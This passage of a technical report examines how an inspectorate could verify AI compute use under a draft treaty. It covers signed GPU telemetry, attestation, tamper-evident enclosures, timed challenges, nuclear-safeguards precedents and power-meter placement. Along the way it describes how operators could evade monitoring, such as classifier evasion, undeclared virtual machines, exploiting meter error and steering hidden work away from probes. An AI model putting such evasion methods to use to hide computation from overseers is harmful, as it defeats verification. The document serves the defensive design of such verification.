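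The chip then has to sign the reading with a secret key held in its hardware. Anyone with the matching public key can check which chip signed the reading and whether the reading has changed since. Someone could still replay last week's reading, because its signature is also valid. The inspectorate can prevent this by sending a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, for the chip to include in the signed message. A reading signed before the inspectorate chose the number cannot contain it. Without signatures and nonces, someone on the network path could replace a training run's telemetry with that of a permitted job.

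Finally, the inspectorate has to check that the monitoring software is the version it approved, including the program, the classifier's parameters and the code that turns raw readings into the classifier's inputs. Otherwise, the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

How much software needs this last guarantee depends on where the classification happens. If the inspectorate receives the signed raw readings and runs the classifier on its own computers, only the small program that collects the readings needs checking at the operator's site. The inspectorate then learns more about the operator's business, but it can keep the classifier secret. Secrecy is valuable because in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, evaders who could inspect the classifier at first escaped it up to 94 percent of the time. An operator asked to run the classifier beside its own models would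 probably insist on examining it.

None of this forces the operator to send any telemetry. The paper's threat model also requires that the operator cannot switch off the polling, but signatures cannot prevent someone from unplugging a cable. An agreement would need to require the operator to explain any missing telemetry. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar rule for tamper alarms, in which each accelerator would regularly send an all-clear signal and inspectors would investigate any accelerator that failed to send one on schedule.

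### What attestation and confidential computing supply

NVIDIA's data-center GPUs already support attestation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the system, describes how it works. Each chip contains a secret fixed at manufacture and combines it with measurements of its firmware to derive a signing key. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates ending in a root certificate, then obtains a signed report from the GPU. The report has 64 records, each with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a component such as firmware or a configuration. If the hashes match an approved list, the verifier can conclude that the GPU is genuine and running known firmware. The hashes don't show how much power the chip has drawn or what it has computed since it started.

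Confidential computing uses attestation to set up a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects a customer's code and data from the machine's owner. This lets a cloud tenant run software on hardware it doesn't control and check that nobody has altered the software. An inspectorate with a monitoring program in an operator's data center is in much the same position.

Confidential computing on GPUs has improved quickly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100, NVIDIA's first GPU with this mode, protected neither its main memory nor the NVLink traffic between GPUs. The next generation added encryption for both. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, tested the mode on a server with eight B200 GPUs. It slowed well-configured inference by about 1 to 3 percent and training by 10 to 13 percent, while unadjusted standard inference software slowed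 by 30 to 40 percent. They measured only the slowdown, not whether the protection was secure. They also left out communication between servers, which any large training run needs.

Of the three guarantees, verified monitoring software is the closest to being available. The components needed for signed, fresh readings also exist, since the chips have hardware keys and attestation reports can include a nonce. The third guarantee, a protected path from the sensor, is missing. Monfared and colleagues write that even the H100 has no built-in sealed logging, and Kimpson and colleagues found no tamper-resistant way to read the counters.

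Confidential computing can also interfere with monitoring, because detailed measurements of a chip's activity can leak the secrets that the mode is meant to protect. On the B200, the mode disables profiling of individual kernels and restricts fine-grained timers. Gloria Z points to an attack that used a processor's performance counters to recover secrets from its protected environment. More detailed telemetry would therefore give an inspectorate some of the information that the mode is designed to hide.

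Attestation also proves less than an inspectorate would want. It records the software present at launch, but a flaw in the operating system could let someone change that software later. Even at launch, the record can be incomplete. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service in which the security firm Trail of Bits emphasized settings that affect how software behaves but are missing from its measured fingerprint. A telemetry program with an approved fingerprint might still skip half the GPUs because of an unmeasured setting.

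The most serious gap for compute accounting is that an attestation covers only one deployment, not everything a machine does. An operator could show valid attestations for all its declared work and start a second virtual machine without telling the inspectorate. Gloria Z gives the example of a site that has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and leaves 1 percent of its capacity unreported. The hidden work would run at 10^17 operations a second and reach the draft treaty's 10^24 limit in about 116 days.

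The system also depends on trusting the manufacturer, because anyone who holds a chip's secret key, or can issue certificates for new keys, could in principle produce valid reports without having the chip. Two rival governments are unlikely to accept a system in which one country's companies hold all the keys. Physical attacks have broken some of these protections at low cost, and Monfared and colleagues point out that NVIDIA does not intend its confidential computing mode to resist advanced physical attacks.

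Petrie and Aarne think software backed by trusted execution environments may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the software, but is probably not secure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposed extending today's patchwork of attestation to a whole data center and adding tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could view, along with verifiable controls on who enters. Aarne considers the lack of precise standards as much of an obstacle as the missing technology, since governments cannot easily mandate or negotiate over something nobody has specified.

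### Enclosing the accelerator

Dedicated hardware could make telemetry easier to trust. Petrie and Aarne propose a small "guarantee processor" that measures what the accelerator does and signs the results, with a secure enclosure around both that makes it hard to tamper with the connection between them. The guarantee processor can be much simpler than a GPU. Its designers could publish the design, and outside experts could check randomly chosen chips against it, which would reduce the need to trust the accelerator's manufacturer.

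A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure also reacts, by erasing keys or permanently disabling the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past work, provided that inspectors can examine the hardware and nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. Guaranteeing what a chip will do in future requires disabling it if someone tampers with it. An intermediate option is an enclosure whose electrical properties generate the signing key. Opening it changes those properties and destroys the key, so the accelerator can no longer produce valid signatures.

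The enclosure can surround a single chip, a server tray or a whole rack. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but a single breach exposes more accelerators, and something inside is more likely to need repair. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure must also let air or liquid through for cooling without giving an intruder a way in.

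Enclosures of this kind are still some way off for AI chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the existing ones in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Retrofitted parts would be faster to deploy but easier to separate from the accelerator. They write that even the best current enclosures could probably not keep out a state, though they find it hard to estimate what each additional breach would cost. That cost matters because a violation at the scale of the draft treaty would involve many accelerators. Adapting the performance counters that chips already have would be cheaper, but Ansari judges this the weakest option against an adversary, because those counters were designed for debugging and can be accessed by firmware.

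An enclosure with its own power sensor would be similar to the sealed meter that an inspectorate could install outside the accelerator. The main difference is that the enclosure could also give the inspectorate access to memory and network traffic, which a meter on a supply cable cannot. One prototype enclosure already uses high-resolution power measurements.

### Timed challenges to untrusted chips

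Monfared and colleagues instead try to do without trusted hardware. Their inspectorate sends the GPU a calculation, checks the answer and measures how long it took, without using any counter. A GPU that is busy with something else takes longer.

They designed four tests, each of which puts pressure on a different part of the chip.

| Test | What the GPU has to do | What slows the answer | Result |
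|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Search for an input whose hash falls below a target | Other use of the chip's memory and processing units | On a T4, a 7-billion-parameter model caused more delay than a 1.1-billion-parameter one |
| Sequential puzzle | Square large numbers repeatedly, each time starting from the previous result | Other use of the general arithmetic units | On a T4, times were much more predictable than for the hash puzzle and shifted when a language model was running |
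| Matrix puzzle | Multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns | Other use of the tensor units | On an H100, larger models caused longer delays |
| Memory-residency test | Compute a hash from random data that should be in GPU memory | Having to fetch the data from the server's memory | On an H100 with 60 gigabytes of data, the delay exceeded 350 milliseconds |

The memory test gave the clearest signal. The inspectorate fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data, which the operator cannot compress. At unpredictable moments, it sends new nonces, which the GPU must combine with the stored data to compute an answer. The order in which the GPU reads the data depends on earlier steps of the calculation, so the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance. If the operator has moved the data to the server's memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over the much slower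 PCIe link. In 550 measurements on an H100, the times for data in GPU memory did not overlap with those for data in server memory. When the researchers loaded a 72-billion-parameter model alongside the test data, some of the data spilled into the server's memory and the delay was visible.

The three puzzles run continuously, and over ten-minute trials they raised the GPU's power draw and slowed its ordinary work. They would also complicate an external power meter's readings, which would include the power used by the inspectorate's puzzles. The memory test, which issued challenges at random times over two minutes, barely affected power use or speed. However, it occupies memory, and a 60-gigabyte test on an 80-gigabyte H100 leaves room only for a small model. It is therefore better suited to checking that a chip is idle or nearly idle than to monitoring one that is serving a large declared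 model.

A slow answer shows that the chip is running something else, whether training, inference or a scientific simulation. The inspectorate would also need to know which chip answered. Monfared and colleagues use small differences in rounding to identify the model of GPU, but these cannot distinguish two GPUs of the same model. They accept in their threat model that an identical GPU might do the work instead. This is a serious weakness in a data center with thousands of identical GPUs, because an idle one could answer for a busy one. Attestation could tie an answer to a particular chip, but the inspectorate would then be relying on the manufacturer's keys again.

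Monfared and colleagues call their measurements "heuristic indicators of usage" rather than proofs. They set no thresholds for raising an alarm and did not measure how often the tests would miss hidden work or wrongly flag an honest operator. For now, the tests are most useful alongside other evidence. As Gloria Z argues, random challenges make cheating harder because the operator has to keep a false account consistent across several signals at once.

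### Starting with untrusted telemetry

Protected counters are years away, but there is a case for collecting data from unprotected ones now. Under a recent proposal, publicly funded computing clusters would set up an open observatory and contribute telemetry from their AI work, with labels describing each run. Researchers could use the shared archive to build classifiers, test them on different hardware and develop common standards. This first stage would need little new equipment because the counters are already on the chips. Network, electromagnetic and attested measurements could follow.

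Public clusters can offer both scale and published labels, which are hard to find together elsewhere. Frontier companies run AI at the relevant scale but are unlikely to publish labels for their work, while individual researchers can provide labels but not scale. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, which has more than 10,000 GH200s, was used to train Apertus, an open model whose weights and training data are public. Telemetry from runs like this would extend Rahman and Tajdari's data to large clusters, and records of inference for many users at once would be just as valuable.

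Satellite navigation offers an encouraging precedent for independent monitoring. When Europe's Galileo system went down for about a week in July 2019, official channels gave little information, and within about two months volunteers had built a network of receivers to track the satellites' signals themselves. They could do this because the satellites broadcast to everyone and the European Union publishes the signal format. The comparison is limited because GPU telemetry stays inside the data center unless the operator releases it, and nobody was trying to deceive the Galileo volunteers.

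The main objection to the observatory is that only the clusters nobody is worried about will volunteer. Their readings can show what honest work looks like, but not how often a hostile operator would falsify its logs or whether anyone would notice. A company could also join, cite its participation as proof of good conduct and resist anything stricter. A public archive would also give operators genuine recordings of permitted work, which they could replay or use to invent readings. The observatory could limit this by withholding part of the archive, though that would make it less open.

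These objections apply to using the observatory to check compliance, which its first stage is not meant to do. An inspectorate that later obtains protected readings will still need to know how much normal work varies before it can call anything suspicious, and it can start learning this from clusters whose operators have no reason to misreport.

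## Sharing the operator's instruments or installing separate ones

Instead of replacing all of the operator's telemetry, an inspectorate that distrusts it can check how the operator takes its readings, copy the signal before the operator's software handles it, or seal an instrument that both sides use. These options cost more than accepting the operator's figures, but they leave the operator fewer ways to falsify the readings.

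| Arrangement | Who could still alter the result | Main cost to the operator | Main cost to the inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the operator's reading | The operator, anywhere from the sensor to the report | Sending the data | Weak evidence |
| Audit the reading | The operator between visits, or an auditor with a reason to please the operator | Access and staff time | Repeated visits by trained staff |
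| Copy the signal near the sensor | The operator, at the sensor or in the wiring before the copying device | A new device in a working signal line | Devices, and software to interpret the data |
| Share a sealed instrument | The operator, by changing what reaches the sensor or defeating the seal | Restricted repairs and delayed data | Security tests, maintenance and travel |
| Install a separate instrument | The operator, by changing what reaches the sensor or defeating the seal, or the inspectorate's own staff | Space, access and the disclosure of more information | Buying, installing and maintaining the instrument |

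Nuclear inspectorates have tried all five. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and it often needs the same measurements that a plant's operator takes for its own purposes. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes the opponent the IAEA assumes, an operator with a state's resources that knows everything about an instrument except its passwords and secret keys. This operator can probably get a copy of the instrument to practice on, and it can make an exact replacement for any enclosure it damages.

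### Accepting and auditing the operator's readings

In 1969, at West Valley, New York, the IAEA made its first inspection of a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel to recover plutonium and uranium. Inspectors mostly watched the operator take measurements and wrote down their own readings from the operator's instruments, according to Ehinger and Johnson (2009) in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*. This could expose a false entry in the operator's report, but not a gauge that gave false readings. The plant's commercial customers, whose financial settlements depended on the measurements, also had agents take diluted samples and send them to the customers' own laboratories. The IAEA later adopted this practice.

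A cloud customer that pays by the GPU-hour has a similar reason to keep its own count, but an operator that trains its own models has no such customer.

Readings accepted from an operator are more useful when they are hard to falsify together. At a small plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, inspectors monitored 25 tanks with the operator's paper chart recorders. Nobody had authenticated the data, but Ehinger and Johnson note that coordinating false traces by hand would have taken the operator great effort. The nine NVML counters offer much less of this protection because they share one driver.

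An audit examines how the operator produces its figures. At the Rokkasho nuclear reprocessing plant in northern Japan, the operator had to calibrate hundreds of vessels, and the IAEA selected just under 100 of them. For the less important ones, it relied on the operator's calibration data. For more important vessels, inspectors watched at least one calibration run and recorded the data themselves, and for the most important, they fully inspected three runs.

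An inspectorate could rank a data center's power meters in the same way, but the results might not stay valid for as long. An operator can change a digital meter's scale factor within seconds, while a tank keeps its shape after the inspectors leave. The audit would therefore need a way to show later changes to the meter's settings.

### Copying the signal near the sensor

Space, safety or access constraints often make it impossible to install a second sensor, as Ross, Baldwin and colleagues explain in *Verifiable Process Monitoring Through Enhanced Data Authentication*. Cranes and large weighing scales are typical cases. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, and the European Commission developed the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) for such cases. EDAS "branches" the signal from an operator's instrument, sending a copy to the inspectorate while the original continues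 to the operator.

Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues describe the device in *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*. It is a box about 10 centimeters long that sits in the cable between the sensor and the operator's computer, as close to the sensor as possible. The operator's wire runs straight through, and a circuit beside it detects the digital signal. An electrical isolator lets the signal pass into the box's processor but nothing back onto the wire. The processor groups the data into packets, adds the time, signs and encrypts each packet, and sends it to the inspectorate's computer. It also sends regular "heartbeat" messages to show that it is working.

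The signature can also protect the operator. With the public-key method that Ross and colleagues preferred, both sides can check a reading but neither can forge one, so an inspectorate could not fabricate evidence of a violation.

The operator's other worry is that the box might disrupt the plant. In *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues list what operators would require, including that the original signal survive any failure of the box and that staff be able to bypass the box at any time. The bypass is also a weakness, because the prototype could not detect a disconnected cable. The inspectorate would receive no readings, much as if the instrument were idle. By 2016 the design included a disconnection detector, but a tamper-indicating case was still only planned for a commercial version (Thomas, 2016, *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context*).

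Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, tested the system with Sandia at the Springfields fuel factory in the United Kingdom from March to November 2015. They connected one box to a barcode scanner and another to a scale at the entrance where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride arrive and leave. Thomas, Hymel and colleagues report in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that the boxes copied 698 barcode events and 663 weighing events. All the copied data matched the operator's records, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with the plant. The researchers could also reconstruct more of what had happened at the entrance by combining the two streams.

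The trial showed that branching works in an operating plant and that an operator will accept it. It did not test branching against cheating. If the scale had been rigged, EDAS would have copied, signed and delivered the false weight. Thomas therefore presents branching as a complement to independent instruments.

The same method could work for some meters in a data center. EDAS reads two common types of serial connection, RS-232 and RS-485, and many building power meters use RS-485. The method would not work for an accelerator's own power sensor, which is soldered to the board and has no cable to intercept. Copying that signal would require protected counters designed into the hardware. Thomas also suggests connecting EDAS to an instrument's configuration port to record changes to settings or firmware. That would help with the scale-factor problem in an audited meter, at least for changes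 made through the port.

### What a joint-use agreement must settle

Joint-use equipment produces readings that both the operator and the inspectorate rely on. The operator, the inspectorate or the state may own it. Sharing can save money and space. The IAEA also has a legal reason to consider it, because the agency's standard agreement with states requires it to avoid unnecessarily duplicating their accounting systems. A policy the IAEA adopted in 2006 required a formal agreement for sharing. Tolk and Zendel add that a senior official had to approve each agreement and that experts had to look for vulnerabilities in the equipment as the parties would use it.

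The most basic term of sharing an instrument is *access*. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, explain that the IAEA checks a shared instrument and then seals it. After that, the operator may open it only with an inspector present, even if the operator paid for it.

*Repairs and software changes* fall under the same rule. IAEA staff maintain every component that security depends on, and they approve and usually install software updates. A large update may require another vulnerability study. These steps could be a problem in a data center, where an operator may want to fix a newly discovered security flaw the same day.

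Calibration needs its own clause in the agreement. Tolk and Zendel say the agreement should state how the parties will calibrate the instruments. For a shared power meter, it could require both sides to attend the calibration and keep a signed copy of the resulting calibration factor.

The *release of data* may be the hardest term to negotiate. The IAEA generally withholds shared readings until the operator has submitted its declaration, because every instrument has some error and an operator that knows the error can exploit it. Suppose a group of accelerators uses 1,000 megawatt-hours in a month but the shared meter records 985. An operator that sees this figure first can declare 985, and the two records will match. The missing 15 megawatt-hours would run an H100 at 700 watts for about 21,000 hours. At half its peak 16-bit speed, the chip would execute about 4 × 10^22 operations in that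 time, which is above the draft treaty's monitoring threshold.

Data center operators, however, use power readings continuously to avoid overloading circuits. Tolk and colleagues concede that joint use may be unsuitable if a delay would cause the operator significant problems. A shared meter therefore suits a monthly energy total better than live rack readings. Branching cannot solve this problem, because the operator always receives the original signal immediately.

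Sharing instruments with the host government adds a further risk. At Rokkasho, Japan's own inspectorate shared most of the IAEA's systems. Ehinger and Johnson say such arrangements need safeguards against a state using its knowledge of the equipment to help the operator defeat inspections. Any AI agreement under which national regulators and foreign inspectors shared meters would need the same safeguards.

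### The burden on the operator

Operators object that authentication stops them from repairing and maintaining equipment in their own plants, and Tolk and colleagues accept the complaint. If a sealed instrument fails, the operator may have to wait for an inspector, and each visit takes staff away from their work to serve as escorts. Inspectors also have to examine the sealed surfaces periodically, which can require scaffolding. In one plant, the designers had left long sensor cables unprotected, and workers later had to install several hundred meters of tamper-indicating conduit.

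Tolk and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the burden. Equipment that signs its data close to the sensor can send the data over ordinary cables, which leaves fewer surfaces to seal and inspect. Electronics that detect tampering as it happens can replace some physical inspections. The IAEA can also maintain an instrument and update its software over an encrypted connection if the operator consents. Ehinger and Johnson recommend keeping replacement modules on site so that inspectors can make repairs without waiting for a specialist. The operator also benefits because the IAEA pays to maintain the parts it controls.

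These measures would mean fewer visits, but the operator still could not open the instrument alone. Remote maintenance also requires an outside connection into the building, which a data center operator may like even less than an inspector's visit.

Sharing an instrument causes the operator more trouble if its own equipment needs that instrument to keep working. If the shared sensor is inside a rack's power supply, a technician cannot replace a faulty supply without breaking the inspectorate's seal. A separate sensor clipped around the cable can fail without interrupting the power, so the operator can leave it alone until an inspector arrives. An operator that makes frequent repairs therefore has a good reason to prefer separate instruments, although these also give outsiders more independent information about its business.

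### What happened at Rokkasho

Between 1988 and 1992, more than 50 experts met in a forum called LASCAR to consider how to inspect large reprocessing plants. They preferred independent instruments but expected that limits on space and money would sometimes make sharing unavoidable. Japan's Rokkasho plant eventually had more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras, and the IAEA shared most of the systems with the government, the operator or both.

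Joint use turned out to be difficult and expensive. Most installed systems were designed with few or no authentication features, and adding them later raised the total cost significantly. In one case, the IAEA had planned to share the operator's system for measuring plutonium in waste drums, but could not justify the cost of authenticating it and used its own equipment instead. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own and control the equipment, and recommend separate systems for all parties wherever possible.

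They do not compare costs, and their evidence is mainly about retrofitting. Sharing might be much cheaper in new data centers, where an agreement could specify authentication before construction. Rokkasho is more directly relevant to existing data centers, but full separation was never realistic even there. Johnson and Ehinger (2010) write in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* that the IAEA could not afford all the equipment a large commercial plant needs.

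The plant's system for monitoring liquids in tanks was a compromise between separate and shared instruments. The IAEA installed its own high-precision pressure gauges on the 12 most important vessels and measured the volume of liquid in them to within 0.05 percent. For 80 less important vessels, it split the signal from the operator's sensors. Its software then compared the volume leaving each vessel with the volume arriving at the next, so a false reading from a shared sensor might conflict with one from an independent gauge.

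Even the 12 independent gauges relied on the operator's plumbing. Plenteda, Alessandrello and colleagues (2014), in *Hardware and Software Upgrade for the Solution Measurement and Monitor System*, note that the IAEA connected them to the operator's dip tubes, pipes that carry air into the liquid so that the air pressure can indicate the depth. During commissioning, air collected under metal sheaths around the tubes in one of the most important tanks and caused false readings, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great expense. A separately owned power meter would similarly depend on the operator's wiring, because it can measure only the current in the cable it is attached to.

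Interest in sharing has continued. Chew, Nakajima and colleagues describe plans for extensive joint use at J-MOX, a fuel factory on the same site, where the IAEA, the Japanese government and the operator would each own some of the systems. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) identifies a promising application in plants that seal used fuel into canisters for burial. The operator's cranes there record the weight and movement of each load, and inspectors could use this data, which is unlikely to reveal commercial secrets. Detailed power readings from a data center are more sensitive, but a total for a whole row of racks might be acceptable.

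### Whether independence changes what is reported

The nuclear experience provides a lot of evidence about cost but very little about how often operators cheat. Tolk and Zendel write that the only valid answer to whether anyone has ever tampered with inadequately protected equipment is "I don't know". Pollution monitoring offers better evidence on cheating, because researchers have compared interested parties' reports with independent measurements.

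*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The rules already included some protections, such as a three-year limit on auditing the same plant and the threat of losing certification. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and they often paid less for an audit than it would cost to take the required measurements properly, which suggests that some auditors did not take them.

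The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned half of the plants in each region to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
- An independent agency returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate these repeat visits showed them to be.

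Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely emissions varied among plants), with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

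Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from choosing more honest people. But Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

Michael Greenstone and other colleagues later studied China's air-quality stations, which the government switched to automatic monitoring at different times in different cities. They compared reported pollution just before and after each switch, since the air was unlikely to change suddenly on that day. Reported levels of particulate pollution jumped when automation began and stayed higher, which suggests that local officials had been understating them. The timing makes other explanations less likely, though the study was not a randomized experiment.

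Automation alone would do little for a data center, where software already collects the telemetry. The Chinese reform is relevant because it made it harder for people to edit the readings that measured their own performance. Branching and separate meters are meant to do the same.

The Gujarat reforms apply more directly to whoever inspects the meters and interprets their readings. An inspectorate could assign technicians at random, pay them from a common fund and have a second team check some of their work without warning. A sealed meter would lose much of its value if the operator could choose and pay the company that reads it. The recent US commitments, under which AI companies hire their own safety auditors, have the same weakness.

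Some conditions of the Gujarat experiment would be hard to reproduce. It had hundreds of plants and a competitive market of auditors. Only a few companies run the largest AI data centers, and inspectors might later want to work for them. The plants also lacked a state's means to counterfeit an instrument. Their response depended on a regulator that already imposed serious penalties on the worst polluters, and an international inspectorate might not have that power.

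The repeat visits would have to change the most. A factory's emissions vary, but a second team that arrives within a couple of weeks can still check whether the first reading was plausible. A data center may finish a training run and return to ordinary inference before the second team arrives, and a later measurement can't show how much power the run drew. The second reading would have to cover the same hours as the first, so the second team would need to attach portable meters to a random sample of the same cables while the permanent meters are running.

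## Choosing where to place the meters

An inspectorate that installs its own meters has to decide which cables to put them on. A few meters on the site feed would cover the whole data center, but they would measure the accelerators' power together with that of the pumps, chillers and lights. A meter on every accelerator's cable would measure the accelerators alone, but a large site has tens of thousands of them. Metering each rack or row of racks is a compromise.

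### Site, rack or accelerator

The table compares the three options for a site that draws 100 megawatts (MW). Its rack count is based on *From Chips to Grids*, a study of AI's energy use in Europe by the think tank interface. The study estimates that servers draw 55 to 65 percent of a frontier AI cluster's peak power and that each AI rack draws 30 to 120 kilowatts, so 60 MW of servers would fill 500 to 2,000 racks. The accelerator count assumes 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, including a share of the power for the server and its cooling.

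| | Site feed | Rack or row | One accelerator's cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load measured | Everything on the feed, including cooling | Servers, their fans and any network switches | One accelerator board |
| Practical rate | Half-hourly from a billing meter, about 10 readings a second from a dedicated one | About 1 a second from the operator's equipment, 10 from a dedicated meter | Up to about 200,000 a second |
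| Instruments | A few | 500 to 2,000 for racks, or 25 to 100 for rows of 20 | About 67,000 |
| Intrusion | Work on the main electrical equipment | Entry to the computing halls | Opening the servers, and possible exposure of trade secrets |
| What it misses | Which equipment used the power | Which server or chip used the power | The rest of the server, and power that reaches the board another way |

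The sampling rate matters if the inspectorate wants to recognize training by its one-second rhythm. A reading averaged over one second covers a whole cycle, so successive readings are nearly equal and the rhythm disappears. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues found that a facility meter needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A meter that filters out fluctuations too fast for its sampling rate would need about 3.4 readings a second.

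*Bit2Watt* (2026), a security study of GPU power swings, lists rack power distribution units as taking one reading a second, which is too slow. Server sensors can be much faster, and one system in *HPC HW Power Monitoring*, a course on supercomputers, measures each server's power 1,000 times a second to within 2 percent. However, that system is built into the motherboard's firmware, so an inspectorate would have to treat its readings as operator-reported telemetry.

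A monthly energy total does not require frequent readings, because an energy meter keeps a running total. Baker and colleagues suggest counting the hours that accelerators are active with electricity meters on the distribution unit that supplies each server. Readings at this level also include the power drawn by the servers' main processors, where Rahman and Tajdari found that some methods of disguising training leave traces that GPU counters do not record.

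Metering every accelerator would take much more work. 67,000 meters sampling at the rate of Kimpson's probe would produce about 27 gigabytes of data a second, so each meter would have to analyze its own signal or record only occasionally. Baker and colleagues expect that measuring each chip's power precisely may require redesigning the server to fit a device between the chip and its power supply.

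The inspectorate could instead monitor a sample. If 100 accelerators were doing hidden work, a random 1 percent sample would include at least one of them about 63 percent of the time. But the operator can see which cables have probes and could keep hidden work off those accelerators, unless inspectors moved the probes without warning.

A meter farther from the chip can give a clearer signal. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on a single A100, the chip drew about 370 watts, and its draw changed by only a few watts in each cycle because a lone chip doesn't have to wait to exchange results with others. In a large run, the chips' synchronized swings add up, while their independent fluctuations partly cancel. With 10,000 chips, the combined swings are 10,000 times as large as one chip's, but the combined fluctuations are only about 100 times as large.

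### Energy meters and current probes

Utilities bill customers using energy meters, often called revenue-grade because payments depend on their accuracy. Such a meter multiplies simultaneous readings of voltage and current many times during each AC cycle and adds up the results. The total remains accurate even if the voltage drifts or the current and voltage are out of phase.

A clamp-on probe goes around a cable and measures only the current. It needs no electrical contact with the conductor, so technicians can often fit it without switching anything off. To convert its readings to power, the inspectorate has to measure the voltage separately or assume a value. If the true voltage is 2 percent below the assumed one, the calculated power will be 2 percent too high, an error of 2 MW on a 100 MW feed.

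A more serious limitation of Rogowski coils such as Kimpson's is that they miss steady current, which is a large part of the direct current that accelerators draw. A 12-volt cable carries an average of 600 watts if its current swings evenly between 45 and 55 amperes, but only 120 watts if it swings the same way between 5 and 15 amperes. The coil would give the same output in both cases, so adding up its readings cannot give the total energy.

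Kimpson's probe responds to fluctuations from 34 cycles a second to 30 million cycles a second, so a one-second training cycle is too slow for it to register directly. The analysis instead tracks how the strength of the faster fluctuations changes, in steps of 2 milliseconds.

A Rogowski coil cannot detect steady current, so it works much better on alternating current, which reverses direction throughout its 50 or 60 cycles a second and has no steady component. The coil and a voltage sensor can form part of an accurate energy meter at a rack's alternating-current input. On a direct-current cable, the inspectorate would need a sensor that detects steady current, such as a shunt like those on GPU boards or a Hall-effect probe, which responds to the cable's magnetic field.

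### The flow key measurement point

Nuclear inspectorates have well-developed rules for choosing where to measure. They divide a plant into material balance areas, zones where everything that enters, leaves or remains is measurable. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a key measurement point as a place where nuclear material is in a form that allows measurement of its flow or inventory. A scale at the entrance where cylinders arrive is a flow key measurement point, because it measures material in transit.

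At the end of each period, the operator adds receipts to the opening inventory, subtracts shipments and compares the result with a physical count. The difference is the "material unaccounted for". In plants that handle loose powders or liquids, this difference is rarely zero, and inspectors must judge whether measurement error can explain it.

A power feed, like a flow point, is a boundary where someone can measure the quantity that crosses. An inspectorate can also draw up an electricity balance, in which the energy entering the site should equal the energy used by the racks, cooling and other equipment, plus losses and any increase in the energy stored in batteries. A discrepancy would suggest a faulty meter or an unmetered load.

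Two of the IAEA's rules for drawing these boundaries would also suit a data center. The first is that the size of an area should depend on how accurately its balance can be established, which is a reason to divide a large site into several metered zones. The second is that a state can request a special area around a commercially sensitive process. A data center operator could similarly ask for a boundary around a group of racks, with meters only on the cables that enter it.

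The comparison has an important limit. Nuclear inspectors measure the uranium and plutonium that the rules cover, while a data center's electricity meters measure only an input to the computation that an AI agreement would control. Kimpson and colleagues, in their paper on covert compute, found that a power reading alone only weakly limits the amount of hidden computation. Hidden work on metered accelerators also leaves no gap in the electricity balance, because its power passes through the same meters as the power for declared work.

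Missed electricity readings are also harder to replace. If a scale fails, inspectors can weigh the cylinders a week later, provided nobody has moved them. But a data center turns its electricity into heat almost immediately, so inspectors cannot measure it afterward.

### A 100-megawatt site

Suppose the meters on a site's feeds show an average load of 100 megawatts and are accurate to 0.2 percent. The true load could be 200 kilowatts higher, enough for about 133 accelerators at 1.5 kilowatts each. If these were H100s running at half their peak 16-bit speed, they would reach the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in just under two days and its 10^24 limit in about 176 days.

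An accuracy of 0.2 percent is realistic for the meter itself. The 2020 edition of IEC 62053-22, an international standard for high-accuracy electronic energy meters, defines the classes 0.1S, 0.2S and 0.5S. A class 0.2S meter may be off by up to 0.2 percent over most of its range when current and voltage are in step, and by up to 0.4 percent when the current is below 5 percent of its rated value.

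These limits do not include errors from the current and voltage transformers, which reduce a high-voltage feed's current and voltage to levels the meter can handle. If the meter and both kinds of transformer were each off by 0.2 percent in the same direction, the total error would be about 0.6 percent, or 400 accelerators.

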